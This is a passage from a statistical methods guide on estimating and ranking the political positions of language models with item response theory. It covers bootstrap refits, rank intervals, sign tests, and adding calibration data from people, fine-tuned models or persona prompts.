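| 6 | 1.5% |
| 5 | 23.1% |
| 4 | 50.2% |
| 3 | 23.1% |
| 1 or 2 | 2.0% |

When six models are resampled with replacement, any given model is missing from 33% of the resamples, so those resamples give it no position. In the same resamples, an item on which only that model dissents becomes unanimous. Half of the resamples contain exactly four distinct models, which can split into two opposing groups in only seven ways, compared with 31 for six models. The refits therefore mostly show how the estimates would behave in a study with even fewer models.

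The duplicates also make the refits biased as well as variable. Two copies of a model agree on every item, but the program treats them as separate respondents. If the true β is 1.1, two different models at 0.25 would give the same answer to the tidy item only about half the time. The program fits the copies' constant agreement by raising the discriminations.

*The pigeonhole bootstrap* (2007) develops a method for resampling the rows and columns of large tables separately. According to *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011), Peter McCullagh proved that no exact bootstrap exists for such tables, but resampling rows and columns separately overstates the variance only mildly. These results concern averages in large tables, so they don't justify resampling six rows to estimate positions.

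Even 20 models may be too few for standard methods that treat each model as a cluster of answers. Didenko and colleagues cite a common minimum of about 50 clusters. They warn that with 11 to 20 models, tests designed to give false alarms 5% of the time give them 8% to 12% of the time.

Resampling works much better with a large collection of models, and six are too few for a test comparable to the one in *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026). That test used 122 language models and 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of knowledge and reasoning. Each of 1,000 resamples contained 72 models, drawn with replacement. On average, the items' difficulties correlated at 0.99 with those from an original set of 72 models, and their discriminations at 0.97. Both statistics were calculated directly from the scores, without a two-parameter model, and a high correlation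 mainly shows that the items keep their relative order.

### Leave out one model, then one developer

With six models, it is more useful to leave out each model in turn and refit. This takes only six refits, each with five distinct models.

Alignment needs extra care here because the usual standardisation depends on which models are included. If removing F from the six models in the earlier examples left the other five positions unchanged, rescaling those five to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one would still move C from 0.2 to 0.58 and E from 1.0 to 1.55, purely through the change of scale. The researcher should instead give the five remaining models the same mean and standard deviation that they had in the full fit.

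For every refit, she should record:

- how far each remaining model moves, and whether any pair changes order;
- how many split items remain;
- which discriminations change sign or change greatly in size.

She should then remove all the models from one developer at a time. Suppose E and F share a developer, and all 24 split items fit the order of the models, with 14 splitting them between C and E and three between E and F. Without E and F, the other four models agree on those 17 items, and only seven items remain to order them. If A, B, D and C keep their order but their intervals become very wide, the data contain little information about them apart from their contrast with E and F. If their order changes, the original scale may have reflected a trait shared by that developer's models more than a general division between left and right.

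In the larger MMLU-Pro study, item difficulties and discriminations estimated without the 27 Qwen models correlated at about 0.99 with the full results. But that still left 95 models, whereas removing one developer from a study of six models can remove a third of them or more.

A researcher can judge whether a shift is unusually large by repeating the leave-one-out procedure on tables simulated from the fitted model. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026) did this in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* with nine language models and four kinds of test, including refusing harmful requests and following instructions. They asked each model every question 40 times and used a statistical model in which all items discriminate equally.

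Removing one language model at a time shifted an item's difficulty by a median of 0.08 to 0.12 on the log-odds scale, depending on the test. The median shift in the simulations was only about 0.03, so the real shifts were 2.5 to 3.6 times as large. A few items moved by more than 10. This suggests that the real answers departed from the statistical model, although it doesn't show how. Persistent quirks and unequal item discriminations are both plausible causes.

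That study measured abilities and safety behaviour, so its ratios may not apply to ideology. But it shows that a parametric bootstrap can seriously underestimate how much the results depend on the choice of models. The six leave-one-out results shouldn't be turned into a formal 95% interval. It is better to list them and name the model whose removal caused the largest change.

### When a bootstrap and a posterior interval agree

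Seo and colleagues say the parametric bootstrap is widely regarded as a gold standard, and they support their faster method by showing that its standard errors closely match the bootstrap's. This is good evidence that the faster calculation works, but much weaker evidence that the intervals are right, because both methods assume the same formula for how respondents answer.

A shared prior can also produce agreement. For the next table, the researcher holds α at zero, fits the tidy six-answer item under each of three priors, and simulates new answers from each fit.

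| Prior standard deviation of β | Fitted β | Simulated items with the same six answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 10% |
| 5 | 4.5 | 53% |
| 31.6 | 14.2 | 94% |

Under the widest prior, nearly every simulated item again divides the models perfectly, and refitting with that prior gives the same estimate, 14.2. The bootstrap therefore appears to confirm that the item is very sharp, but the sharpness came from the prior. Only refitting the real answers with a different prior would reveal this.

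Two methods can also agree on the average size of the errors but disagree about which positions are uncertain. For the Senate of 1997–98, Lewis and Poole found broadly similar standard errors from the bootstrap and Bayesian simulation, but senators with larger errors under one method tended to have smaller errors under the other, with correlations of about −0.5. The programs placed different limits on extreme positions, which affected which senators had the larger errors.

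Both methods can understate uncertainty when some of the language models are related. Suppose E and F always give the same answer because they are versions of one language model, and the fitted model gives each an 80% chance of agreeing with a typical split item. The simulation draws their answers independently, so they disagree 32% of the time, or on about eight of the 24 items. A posterior interval based on the two-parameter model assumes the same independence, so both methods treat the pair as two separate sources of evidence. If the item parameters were known, the standard error for the average position of E and F would be too small by a factor of about 1.4.

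The researcher can check for this problem by comparing how often each pair of models disagrees in the simulated tables and in the real data. If a related pair disagrees far less often in the real data than in the simulations, she should treat the two models as closer to one respondent than to two, even if the bootstrap and posterior intervals match.

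## Turn positions into ranks without claiming too much

Readers usually turn a chart of positions into a ranking of language models from left to right. A complete ranking of six models requires 15 claims, one for each pair, about which model is further left. The researcher therefore needs to know the error in the difference between each pair's positions, which six separate intervals don't provide.

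### The error in a difference

If two estimated positions have standard errors s₁ and s₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, then

Var(θ₁ − θ₂) = s₁² + s₂² − 2ρs₁s₂.

When two models' estimated positions each have a standard error of 0.3, the standard error of the difference between them is 0.42 if the errors are independent and 0.30 if their correlation is 0.5.

The errors in two models' positions have a strong positive correlation when they share a source. In the earlier example with D and C as anchors, E had a standard error of 0.96 and F one of 1.28. Any error in the distance between the two anchors moves E and F together, so by the same approximation their errors have a correlation of about 0.92. This makes the standard error of the gap between E and F 0.54, whereas treating their errors as independent would give 1.6.

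A published table with one standard error per model doesn't include ρ. If the researcher also publishes her posterior draws, readers can calculate the standard error of the difference between any two models' positions.

### Overlapping intervals and many pairs

Suppose A is at −1.3 and D at −0.3, with independent errors and a standard error of 0.3 each. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.17 to 1.83. It excludes zero, so D can be placed to the right of A even though their individual 95% intervals overlap (−1.89 to −0.71 for A and −0.89 to 0.29 for D).

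The two 95% intervals stop overlapping only when the gap exceeds 1.96 × (s₁ + s₂), or 1.18, but the interval for the difference excludes zero once the gap exceeds 0.83. Whatever the correlation, s₁ + s₂ is never smaller than the standard error of the difference, so intervals that don't overlap are good evidence that a single pair of models differs, while overlap doesn't show whether they differ.

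Some researchers plot 83.4% intervals instead, because for two independent estimates with equal standard errors, these stop overlapping at almost exactly the gap where the difference becomes significant at the 5% level. *When (not) to trust the overlap in confidence intervals* warns that the necessary assumptions fail in most social science applications, and they are doubtful for scaled positions too. If the estimates for A and D had a correlation of 0.5, a gap of 0.59 would be enough to separate them, but their 83.4% intervals would overlap until the gap reached 0.83.

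Comparing many pairs creates the opposite risk, which is finding differences that don't exist. If all six models had the same true position and a researcher checked each of the 15 pairs with its own 95% interval, she would find at least one apparent difference in about 37% of studies. With 20 models, the figure is about 92%.

Chance also exaggerates the extremes. If six models shared one position and each estimate had an independent standard error of 0.3, the estimate furthest right would on average be 0.38 too far right. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated that the same effect adds between 0.09 and 3.86 percentage points to the top score on 14 benchmarks of ability. For the same reason, a headline about the "most conservative" model is likely to overstate how conservative that model is.

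### A comparison without a scaling model

The researcher can compare two models without estimating any β or α. She decides which answer to each item is right-wing, then looks only at the items on which the models differ.

Suppose the two models differ on 8 of the 60 items, and the second model gives the right-wing answer on six of those. If the models had the same position, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. Eight tosses can fall in 256 ways, and 74 of them are at least as lopsided as 6–2 in either direction. The exact two-sided sign test therefore gives p = 74/256, or 0.29. Even a 7–1 split gives 0.07. Only an 8–0 split falls below the usual threshold of 0.05, with p = 0.008. If two models differ on five items or fewer, no split can fall below it.

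The coin-toss assumption follows from the two-parameter model. Two language models at the same position have the same probability p of agreeing with a given item. The chance that only the first agrees is p(1 − p), and so is the chance that only the second does. This holds for every β and α, so the test doesn't need estimates of these item parameters, which are the least reliable part of scaling with six respondents. Mistakes in coding which answer is right-wing make real differences harder to detect, but they don't cause false alarms, provided she codes the items before seeing the answers.

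The test assumes that disagreements are independent, so several items on one topic can make the evidence look stronger than it is. Repeated queries don't count as additional independent disagreements. The test also gives every disagreement the same weight.

This simplicity reduces statistical power. If the true gap is 1 and every β is 1, about 73% of disagreements go in the expected direction. The researcher would then need about 37 disagreements to have roughly an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and her questionnaire has only 24 split items. A scaling model can get more precision from the same answers, but the extra precision comes from its estimated weights and its priors. If the scaling model separates two models with high confidence when they differ on eight items, with six going one way and two the other, she should check which weights produce that result.

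### Ranks from joint draws

Posterior draws offer a direct way to express uncertainty about ranks. Clinton and colleagues use this procedure:

1. Draw all the positions together from their joint posterior distribution.
2. Sort them from left to right.
3. Record who holds each rank of interest.
4. Repeat many times and report how often each respondent held each rank.

The procedure needs no formula for the uncertainty of a rank. Such a formula would be awkward to derive because each rank depends on every model's position.

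They applied it to the US Senate of 1999–2000, using 596 non-unanimous votes. Susan Collins held the 50th place, the median, with a probability of 0.98, and Olympia Snowe was the only other senator with any chance of holding it. The 33rd place matters because that senator can decide whether the Senate overrides a liberal president's veto. Twenty-two senators had a discernible chance of holding that place, and ten of them had more than a 5% chance. The most likely, Max Baucus, had only a 12% chance.

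The data still located the 33rd *position* quite precisely. Several senators were close together there, so small errors could change their order without moving the 33rd position much. A study of language models can likewise provide good evidence that some model is near 0.2 but poor evidence about which one.

If we make independent draws for the imaginary study, with a standard deviation of 0.3 around the same six positions as before, A is to the left of B in 76% of draws and D is to the left of C in 88%. The complete order A, B, D, C, E, F appears in only about 49% of draws, so a numbered list of the six models would be wrong about as often as it was right, even though most of its separate claims are probably true.

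Ranks also distort distances. Clinton and colleagues compared senators' positions before and after James Jeffords left the Republican Party in 2001. Paul Wellstone's estimated position shifted the most, by about 0.75 to the left, but he was already near the left end and had few colleagues to pass. Tom Daschle's rank changed the most, by 31 places to the right. If a new version of a language model moves three places, it may have moved a long way or only a short distance through a crowded part of the scale.

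### Rank intervals that hold for every model at once

A rank interval is the set of ranks that the data leave plausible for one model. In *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods*, Mogstad, Romano and colleagues (2020) construct it by counting how many others are clearly ahead and how many are clearly behind. One of their examples ranks five areas of the United States by children's upward mobility, and Trenton has the third-highest estimate. They subtract each other area's mobility from Trenton's and compute a confidence interval for the difference. The interval is entirely below zero for Linton, which is therefore clearly ahead of Trenton, and entirely above zero for Albany, which is clearly behind. The intervals for Gordon and Jordan include zero, so either could be ahead of Trenton or behind it. Trenton's rank could therefore be 2, 3 or 4.

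When N language models are ranked from left to right, a model with L models clearly to its left and R clearly to its right has a rank between 1 + L and N − R.

The intervals for the differences have to be wide enough to be correct all at once with 95% probability. The researcher can find the right width from her joint draws:

1. In each draw, calculate how far each of the 15 differences lies from its average, in units of that difference's standard error.
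2. Keep the largest of the 15 values, ignoring signs.
3. Find the number that 95% of these maxima fall below, and use it instead of 1.96 for every pair.

With six independent and equally precise positions, that number is 2.85. The gap needed to separate two models rises from 0.83 to 1.21, and the rank intervals change as follows.

| Model | Position | Ranks if each pair has its own 95% interval | Ranks if all 15 intervals hold at once |
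|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.3 | 1–2 | 1–3 |
| B | −1.0 | 1–3 | 1–4 |
| D | −0.3 | 2–4 | 1–4 |
| C | 0.2 | 3–5 | 2–6 |
| E | 1.0 | 4–6 | 4–6 |
| F | 1.4 | 5–6 | 4–6 |

The last column is the one to publish if the report discusses whichever models turn out to be interesting. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) points out that the guarantee for that column still holds when someone picks the models after seeing the ranking. If the researcher had committed in advance to ranking only C, only five differences would have to hold at once. The necessary gap would then be a little under 1.1, and C's interval would be 3–5 instead of 2–6.

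Klein, Wright and Wieczorek (2020), in *A joint confidence region for an overall ranking of populations*, start with an interval for each value and widen the intervals so that they all hold at once. They then find the range of possible ranks for each population by counting the intervals that don't overlap with its own. Their example ranks the 50 states and Washington, DC, by average commuting time. Alabama's estimated rank is 27, with a range of 21 to 33 at 90% confidence. One version of the method needs only a table of estimates and standard errors, so a reader can apply it to someone else's study. However, the method is conservative. For the six models, it requires a gap of 1.58 between two estimates and separates five pairs, while the intervals for differences separate seven. Mogstad and colleagues prove that when the errors are independent and equally large, working from differences never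 gives wider rank intervals. *csranks* (2024) introduces an R package that implements their method.

Rank intervals can also come from pairwise tests. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, compare models pair by pair, correct for the number of tests with Holm's method, and count the differences that remain significant. The researcher could do this with sign tests and get a ranking without a scaling model. With 15 pairs, however, Holm's method requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/15, or 0.0033. Two models would need at least ten disagreements to get below that threshold, even if all of them went in the same direction.

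All of these procedures use the estimated standard errors, so any fault in those errors affects the results, including the overly narrow intervals that Peress warns about in work on small chambers. If the researcher reports standard errors of 0.3 and the true ones are 0.4, six models at the same position will show at least one false separation in about 27% of studies instead of 5%.

### Why the ordinary bootstrap fails near ties

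Reporting the middle 95% of each model's ranks across bootstrap refits works well when the models are far apart but badly when some of them are close together.

Hall and Miller (2009), in *Using the bootstrap to quantify the authority of an empirical ranking*, explain the bootstrap's failure with an example of five units whose true values are identical. Over repeated studies, each unit should take every rank from 1 to 5 equally often, with an average of 3. But in any one study, the estimates differ by chance. Suppose one unit's estimate is one standard error above the other four. The bootstrap treats that lead as real and adds new noise around it. Across the resamples, the unit's average rank is 1.95, and the variance of its rank is 1.4 instead of 2. The resulting interval is off-centre and too narrow.

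In simulations by Neuhof and Benjamini, bootstrap rank intervals covered the true ranks 98% of the time without ties but only 66% of the time with them. Mogstad and colleagues show that when all the units are tied, coverage is too low with three or more units and falls towards zero as the number of units grows.

Xie, Singh and Zhang (2009), in *Confidence Intervals for Population Ranks in the Presence of Ties*, warn that Bayesian rank intervals may also miss their intended coverage when there are ties or near ties. With a flat prior and six models that share the same true position, the posterior would give at least one pair a more than 97.5% probability of being in a particular order in about 37% of studies, the same figure as for separate intervals. The guarantee that Bayesian intervals are right on average over the prior still holds, because a continuous prior gives exact ties a probability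 of zero. But six models trained on much the same text could easily be nearly tied, so posterior ranks are better used to describe the draws than to prove an order.

Hall and Miller propose drawing smaller resamples, which adds enough noise to hide accidental gaps but not large real ones. When they ranked 75 Australian schools by exam results, resamples about a third of the original size made the intervals 58% longer on average. The method needs resamples that are small compared with the data but still large in themselves, which a short questionnaire can't provide. Xu and colleagues draw N^0.9 tasks from N, or 268 from a benchmark of 500, and acknowledge that there is no universal rule for choosing the size. With their formula, the researcher would draw 39 of the 60 items, and only about 16 of those would be split items. Refits to so few split items would depend even more on the priors.

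It is safer to bootstrap the differences and then count. *Finite- and Large-Sample Inference for Ranks using Multinomial Data* (2024) found that bootstrap intervals for differences between proportions can be too narrow when the proportions are estimated from only 10 to 100 observations. The rank intervals built from them still reached their nominal coverage in every case, because a rank depends only on the signs of the differences. That study had no item parameters to estimate, so the researcher should include rank intervals in her own coverage test.

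### Report groups of unresolved models

*Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) calls a pair of models "resolved" if the interval for their difference excludes zero and "unresolved" if it doesn't. In the imaginary study, the simultaneous intervals resolve seven of the 15 pairs: A, B and D are to the left of E and F, and A is also to the left of C. The other eight pairs are unresolved.

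Longer lists need a more systematic format, such as the tiers Xu and colleagues use for leaderboards. They start with the top model and keep adding the next one as long as all the rank intervals in the tier share at least one rank. On a software benchmark with 173 models, this method put 13 in the leading tier.

Tiers work less well on an ideological scale, which has no top, so the tiers depend on which end the researcher starts from. In the last column of the rank table, starting from the left puts A, B, D and C in one tier and E and F in the other. Starting from the right puts F, E, C, D and B in one tier and leaves A alone. Both versions also put some resolved pairs in the same tier, such as A and C when starting from the left.

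Overlapping groups avoid these problems. The researcher gives two models a common letter if, and only if, their order is unresolved:

| Model | Position | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| A | −1.3 | a |
| B | −1.0 | a, b |
| D | −0.3 | a, b |
| C | 0.2 | b, c |
| E | 1.0 | c |
| F | 1.4 | c |

When some positions are much less certain than others, the letters can become hard to read. A triangular grid with one cell for each pair is then clearer, and *When (not) to trust the overlap in confidence intervals* recommends such a display for comparisons in general. Rank intervals can't replace the grid. B's interval of 1–4 and E's of 4–6 both include rank 4, yet the data are enough to tell B and E apart. Klein and colleagues point out the opposite problem, where Alabama's interval excludes Delaware's estimated rank of 36 although their method can't tell the two states' commuting times apart.

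### Unresolved does not mean equal

"Unresolved" can't mean "equal". A and D are unresolved, and so are D and C. If both pairs were equal, A and C would be equal too, but the data separate them.

An unresolved pair may be far apart. D and C have an estimated gap of 0.5, and the 95% interval for that pair alone runs from −0.33 to 1.33. The upper end is about half the distance between A and F, so the data don't show that D and C "share the same ideology".

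To claim that two models are nearly equal, a researcher has to choose a margin in advance and show that the whole interval for their difference lies inside it. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* uses a margin of two percentage points of accuracy to set aside differences too small to matter. An ideological scale has no unit as familiar as that, but the researcher can translate a margin into how often each model would agree with an item. For example, if two models are 0.3 apart and equally far from the midpoint of an item with β = 2, on opposite sides, one agrees with it 57% of the time and the other 43%.

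With standard errors of 0.3, no pair could pass that test. Even if two models had the same estimated position, the interval for their difference would run from −0.83 to 0.83. Narrowing it to between −0.3 and 0.3 would take nearly eight times as many equally informative items, even if the researcher already knew every β and α.

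## Add information when the models alone are too few

Better software can't make up for having too few models. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared four estimation tools under 18,000 simulated conditions. The tools that could handle large benchmarks gave unreliable item estimates and rankings when there were few models or when the models' abilities were not normally distributed. A researcher whose intervals are too wide therefore has to add outside information or estimate fewer parameters.

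Each remedy replaces missing data with an assumption. For six models and 60 items, the main options are:

| Approach | Unknowns | Answers | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models alone | 124 | 360 | The priors are reasonable |
| Item parameters taken from people | 6 | 360 | Items relate to ideology in models as they do in people |
| 100 artificial respondents added | 224 | 6,360 | The additions differ from one another as the six models do |
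| Equal discriminations | 65 | 360 | Every item separates left from right equally sharply |

### Let people calibrate the items

The researcher can give her 60 items to 1,000 people, estimate every β and α from their answers, and hold those values fixed while she places the six models. She can instead use joint scaling, which fits people and models together, as Aldahoul and colleagues did with Supreme Court justices and language models. With 1,000 people and six models, the two approaches give nearly the same result because people supply over 99% of the answers.

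She can also use the survey respondents to define the scale, with zero at their average position and one unit equal to the standard deviation of their positions. Replacing a model then no longer shifts the scale.

With the item parameters fixed, each item adds β²p(1 − p) to the information about a model's position, where p is the model's chance of agreeing. The fixed-item standard error is

1/√[Σⱼ βⱼ²pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)].

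With 40 items at β = 1.5, if the model is equally likely to agree or disagree with each, the information is 40 × 2.25 × 0.25 = 22.5 and the standard error is 0.21. If the model agrees with each item 90% of the time, the information falls to 40 × 2.25 × 0.09 = 8.1 and the standard error rises to 0.35. Reducing the standard error to 0.21 again would take 111 such items.

A 90% chance of agreeing means the model is about 1.5 units from the item's midpoint. The researcher should therefore choose items with midpoints near the models. If all six models lean left, questions on which left-wing people disagree will be more useful than questions that divide left from right.

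Unanimous items also become useful. They still can't change the models' order, but a statement that all six models accept and most people reject is evidence about where the whole group stands relative to people.

The survey doesn't have to be enormous. If people's positions were known and followed a standard normal distribution, the standard error for a β of 1.5 would be about 0.10 with 1,000 people and 0.33 with 100. The same formula gives 1.3 with six respondents, but it understates the error for so few.

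A standard error calculated with fixed item parameters is only a lower limit, because it ignores the error in those parameters. Takayama and Shimizu calculated standard errors with and without that error for 22 language models on 57 subjects from MMLU, a benchmark of knowledge and reasoning, after calibrating the questions on about 6,500 model entries. The typical standard error was 0.175 without it and 0.239 with it.

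### Do items work the same way in models and people?

Human calibration requires *measurement invariance*. *Position* (2025) defines this to mean that a person and a language model with the same position must have the same probability of giving each answer. In the two-parameter model, this means both groups share every β and every α.

A weaker condition is that people and models share β but not α. Human weights can then still order the models, because α doesn't affect the order, but the researcher can no longer say how far the models are from people.

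Political scientists have had trouble with this assumption even when every respondent was human. In a preliminary draft, *Has Joint Scaling Solved the Achen Objection to Miller and Stokes?*, Lewis and Tausanovitch (2013) examined two datasets used to scale legislators and citizens together. They compared a fit in which both groups shared item parameters with one in which each group had its own, and firmly rejected the shared parameters in both datasets. They point out that legislators vote after briefings from trained staff, while survey respondents make snap judgements with little at stake.

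They also found that forcing the groups to share parameters worsened the fit more than moving the groups far apart on the scale did. Anyone who accepts the loss of fit from sharing parameters must therefore accept a wide range of possible distances between legislators and citizens. Jessee (2016), in *(How) Can We Estimate the Ideology of Citizens and Political Elites*, also warns that the standard method can perform poorly, and offers a way to check how much the results depend on the method's assumptions.

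Studies of language models give further reason to doubt that human item parameters suit them. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reviews earlier tests in which three models took a standard personality questionnaire. The models tended to agree both with statements describing a trait and with statements describing its opposite, a bias of up to 1.5 points on the answer scale. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) reports that a single dimension accounted for 47.1% of the variance between 50 models in their scores on 45 human questionnaires. If people don't differ along that dimension, human item parameters will miss much of what distinguishes the models.

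A general tendency to agree is fairly easy to guard against. Suppose it raises a model's log-odds of agreeing by 0.75 on all 40 items. If agreement is always the right-wing answer and β is 1.5, the model appears 0.5 units too far right. If agreement is the right-wing answer to half the items and the left-wing answer to the other half, the errors from the two halves roughly cancel.

Comparisons among models are also safer than comparisons between models and people, because an error that affects all six models equally leaves the gaps between them nearly unchanged. *Multidimensional Political Attitudes and Polarization Across 141 Countries* (2026) similarly treats gaps between groups within one country as the results least affected by its assumption of shared item parameters, which it calls its most consequential assumption and "not exactly true". For social liberalism, it advises reading the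 country results as a ranking, not as measured distances.

### Test the items one at a time

An item shows *differential functioning* if two groups at the same position have different chances of agreeing with it. The researcher can look for such items as follows:

1. Estimate β and α for every item from the people's answers.
2. For each item, use the other 59 to estimate the models' positions.
3. Calculate how many of the six models should agree with the item, and compare this with the number that do.
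4. Correct for having run 60 tests, remove the items that fail, and report how far the models move.

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) ran a related test on about 100 language models in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, comparing translated questions with the English originals. They put the languages on a common scale using the quarter of the questions whose difficulty ranking changed least across languages, then tested the rest for changes in difficulty. On average, 48% of the mathematics questions and 32% of the MMLU questions were significantly easier or harder than in English. Translation alone can therefore change the difficulty of many items, even when the same models answer them.

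A test with only six models has much less power. With 60 items, a simple correction for multiple tests requires a p-value below 0.05/60, or about 0.0008. If the models answer independently, an item can fail only if all six give answers that each have a probability of about 30% or less under the human parameters (0.3⁶ is 0.0007). An item that passes may still work differently in models than in people.

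For a broader check with more power, the researcher can split the 40 items into two sets that place people consistently, then place each model using each set separately. If a model's answers are evenly balanced, each of its two positions has a standard error of 0.30, so a difference of more than 0.83 between them suggests that the human parameters don't fit that model.

Neither test can detect a bias that pushes every answer to the left in proportion to the item's β, because it would look exactly like a left-wing position. For example, if models have learned to give answers that sound considerate, and people on the left happen to favour those answers, the scale can't separate that habit from ideology.

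### Use answer probabilities

A language model generates text by assigning a probability to each possible next word or word fragment. If the prompt makes the model answer "agree" or "disagree" immediately, a researcher can sometimes record the probability of "agree" instead of a single answer.

Takayama and Shimizu developed a way to use both kinds of data in one two-parameter model. Their work concerns correct answers on ability tests, but the formula is the same. They tested the method on simulated data with these settings:

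| Feature | Setting |
|---|---|
| Varying the respondents | 25 to 1,000, each answering 100 items |
| Varying the items | 25 to 1,000, each answered by 100 respondents |
| Data sets per condition | 100 |
| True positions | Standard normal |
| True β | 0.85 to 3.4, always positive |
| True midpoints | −2 to 2 |
| Answers | Five repeats per respondent and item |
| Dependence | None between respondents, items or repeats |

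Item error shrank as 1/√N and position error as 1/√J for both kinds of answer. If item error also shrank this way in very small studies, halving it in a six-model study would mean increasing the number of models from six to 24.

Each respondent provided more information with answer probabilities than with yes-or-no answers. Adding 50 respondents with answer probabilities to an initial 100 with yes-or-no answers reduced the item error slightly more than adding another 100 with yes-or-no answers.

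A rough calculation explains why. When the chance of agreeing is 0.5, a simulated probability has only about 5% of the variance of a yes-or-no answer. The method gives all answers equal weight, so the error variance of an item parameter is roughly proportional to

- (100 + 50 × 0.05)/150² = 0.0046 after adding 50 respondents with probabilities;
- 200/200² = 0.0050 after adding 100 with yes-or-no answers.

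Equal weighting can also worsen the item estimates, as it did at first when Takayama and Shimizu added yes-or-no respondents to 100 respondents whose answers were probabilities. In both experiments, the estimates of the original respondents' positions became little more precise, because those respondents still answered the same 100 items.

The simulated respondents had no persistent quirks, which matters for a study of ideology. If each model has a fixed quirk on each item, with a standard deviation of 1 on the log-odds scale, the noise variance per respondent near a 50% chance of agreeing is about 1.8 for five yes-or-no answers and 1.04 for five probabilities. The same calculation gives 0.0103 for adding 50 respondents with probabilities and 0.0090 for adding 100 with yes-or-no answers, so the larger group now does better. Asking for probabilities, like repeating queries, does not remove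 the quirks.

Next-word probabilities are also sometimes unavailable. Some companies don't provide them, and a model that reasons before answering has no direct next-word probability for its final answer.

The way researchers collect answers can also affect the results. Takayama and Shimizu compared 22 models that appeared on both the Open LLM Leaderboard, which records probabilities, and HELM, which records whether a generated answer is correct. With the same item parameters, the HELM answers usually gave higher ability estimates. When they replaced each set of probabilities with its most probable option, much of the difference in average scores disappeared, but differences in both directions remained for particular models and subjects.

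In a political questionnaire, a model with a 70% chance of agreeing would score 0.7 if the researcher records the probability, and usually 1 if the researcher records a single answer at temperature zero. If a researcher collects probabilities for some models and single answers for others, the second group can look more extreme just because it was measured differently.

### Add fine-tuned models

A researcher who can't find enough existing models can make more by fine-tuning (further training) the ones she has. Wachter and colleagues fine-tuned liberal and conservative versions of GPT-3.5 and Llama, then used them and the two originals to estimate item parameters for scoring other models.

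They let the language models answer in their own words and used another language model to classify each response as one of four levels of agreement or as a refusal. They then fitted one statistical model to the refusals and another to the remaining answers. Separating the two keeps a language model that refuses to answer from appearing moderate.

| Model | Refusals |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 92.6% |
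| Liberal GPT | 0.4% |
| Conservative GPT | 1.7% |
| Llama | 55.0% |
| Liberal Llama | 3.5% |
| Conservative Llama | 12.6% |

The original models' positions fell between those of their liberal and conservative versions, and Wachter and colleagues conclude that the originals are largely balanced. The refusal rates are good evidence that ChatGPT usually avoided taking sides on these items, but the positions are much weaker evidence of balance.

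First, ChatGPT answered only about eight of the 105 items in an average run. Even if β were 1.5 for all eight and every midpoint were at ChatGPT's position, the fixed-item standard error for one run would be 0.47. Pooling the runs reduces random noise, but the items ChatGPT answers may not be typical of the questionnaire.

Second, when researchers train two versions of a model in opposite directions, the original will normally fall between them, even if it leans clearly to one side. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that their scores are relative to the fine-tuned baselines and describe the work as a pilot study.

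Fine-tuned versions may also be poor substitutes for the models a researcher wants to rank. The discriminations (β) estimated from them reflect which answers the training texts changed. If those texts discuss gun control at length and barely mention pensions, the gun items will get high β, even if ordinary models differ more over pensions. The researcher can check this by estimating β separately from the GPT and Llama versions. If the two sets of estimates disagree, they are unlikely to suit models from a third developer.

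### Add simulated people

Persona prompts are an easier way to add respondents. The researcher asks one model to answer as a 40-year-old teacher on the left, then as a retired farmer on the right, and so on. This can produce a thousand respondents, but their answers all come from the same model.

*Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (Fuentes-Jofre and Candia, 2026) tested how well such personas reproduce real people's choices between pairs of policies. The human data came from 1,991 adults in Chile, 843 in France and 434 in Brazil. Models from the Qwen3, Gemma 4 and Ministral 3 families received each person's background, usually including their left-right self-placement, and chose between the same pairs.

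In the main comparisons, the variance of the personas' positions was only 0.4% to 10.5% of the human variance. This limits their use for calibration, because respondents with similar positions provide little information about β. Even if the personas were accurate in every other way, using a thousand of them to estimate a β of 1.5 would work only about as well as using 240 people if the variance were 10.5% of the human variance, or 11 people if it were 0.4%.

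The personas' political differences also depended on the prompt. Swapping the order of the two policies changed between 12% and 31% of the choices. The left-right dimension had come from the prompt's label for the person's left-right self-placement. When the prompt omitted that label, the Chilean personas' choices no longer predicted the person's self-placement better than always guessing the more common side.

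A small change to that label could reverse the dimension. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia first gave Qwen3-32B each persona's self-placement as a number alone, then also told it which end of the scale was left and which was right. In Chile, the correlation between how policies divided left from right among people and how they did so among personas rose from −0.44 to 0.41. Calibrating items on the first set of personas would probably have given many values of β the wrong sign. Yet the personas' choices matched real people's only about four percentage points more often after the change.

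Adding language models to a human sample has also had mixed results in education. Takayama and Shimizu cite Liu, Bhandari and Pardos (2025), who used six language models to help calibrate test questions and found some potential benefits. However, the models covered a narrow range of ability, and the results depended on how the researchers combined the models with people.

Before using artificial respondents of either kind, the researcher should check whether they predict how existing models differ. She can calibrate the items on the artificial respondents and calculate how probable the six real models' answers are under the resulting item values. She then shuffles the β values among the items and repeats the calculation. If the answers are no more probable under the original values than under the shuffled ones, the artificial respondents haven't helped.

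### Estimate fewer item parameters

The researcher can also use a simpler statistical model. She codes every item so that agreement is the right-wing answer and gives all items the same β. This leaves N + J − 1 parameters, or 65 instead of 124. This model ranks the language models in the same order as their shares of right-wing answers.

Equal weights are wrong if some items discriminate better than others, but poorly estimated weights can be worse. Suppose 12 of the 24 split items have β = 2, the other 12 have β = 0.5, and all the midpoints are near the models. Compared with using the true weights, a rough calculation gives these results:

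| Weights | Increase in a position's standard error |
|---|---|
| Equal | 17% |
| Estimated from six models without a prior | 35% |

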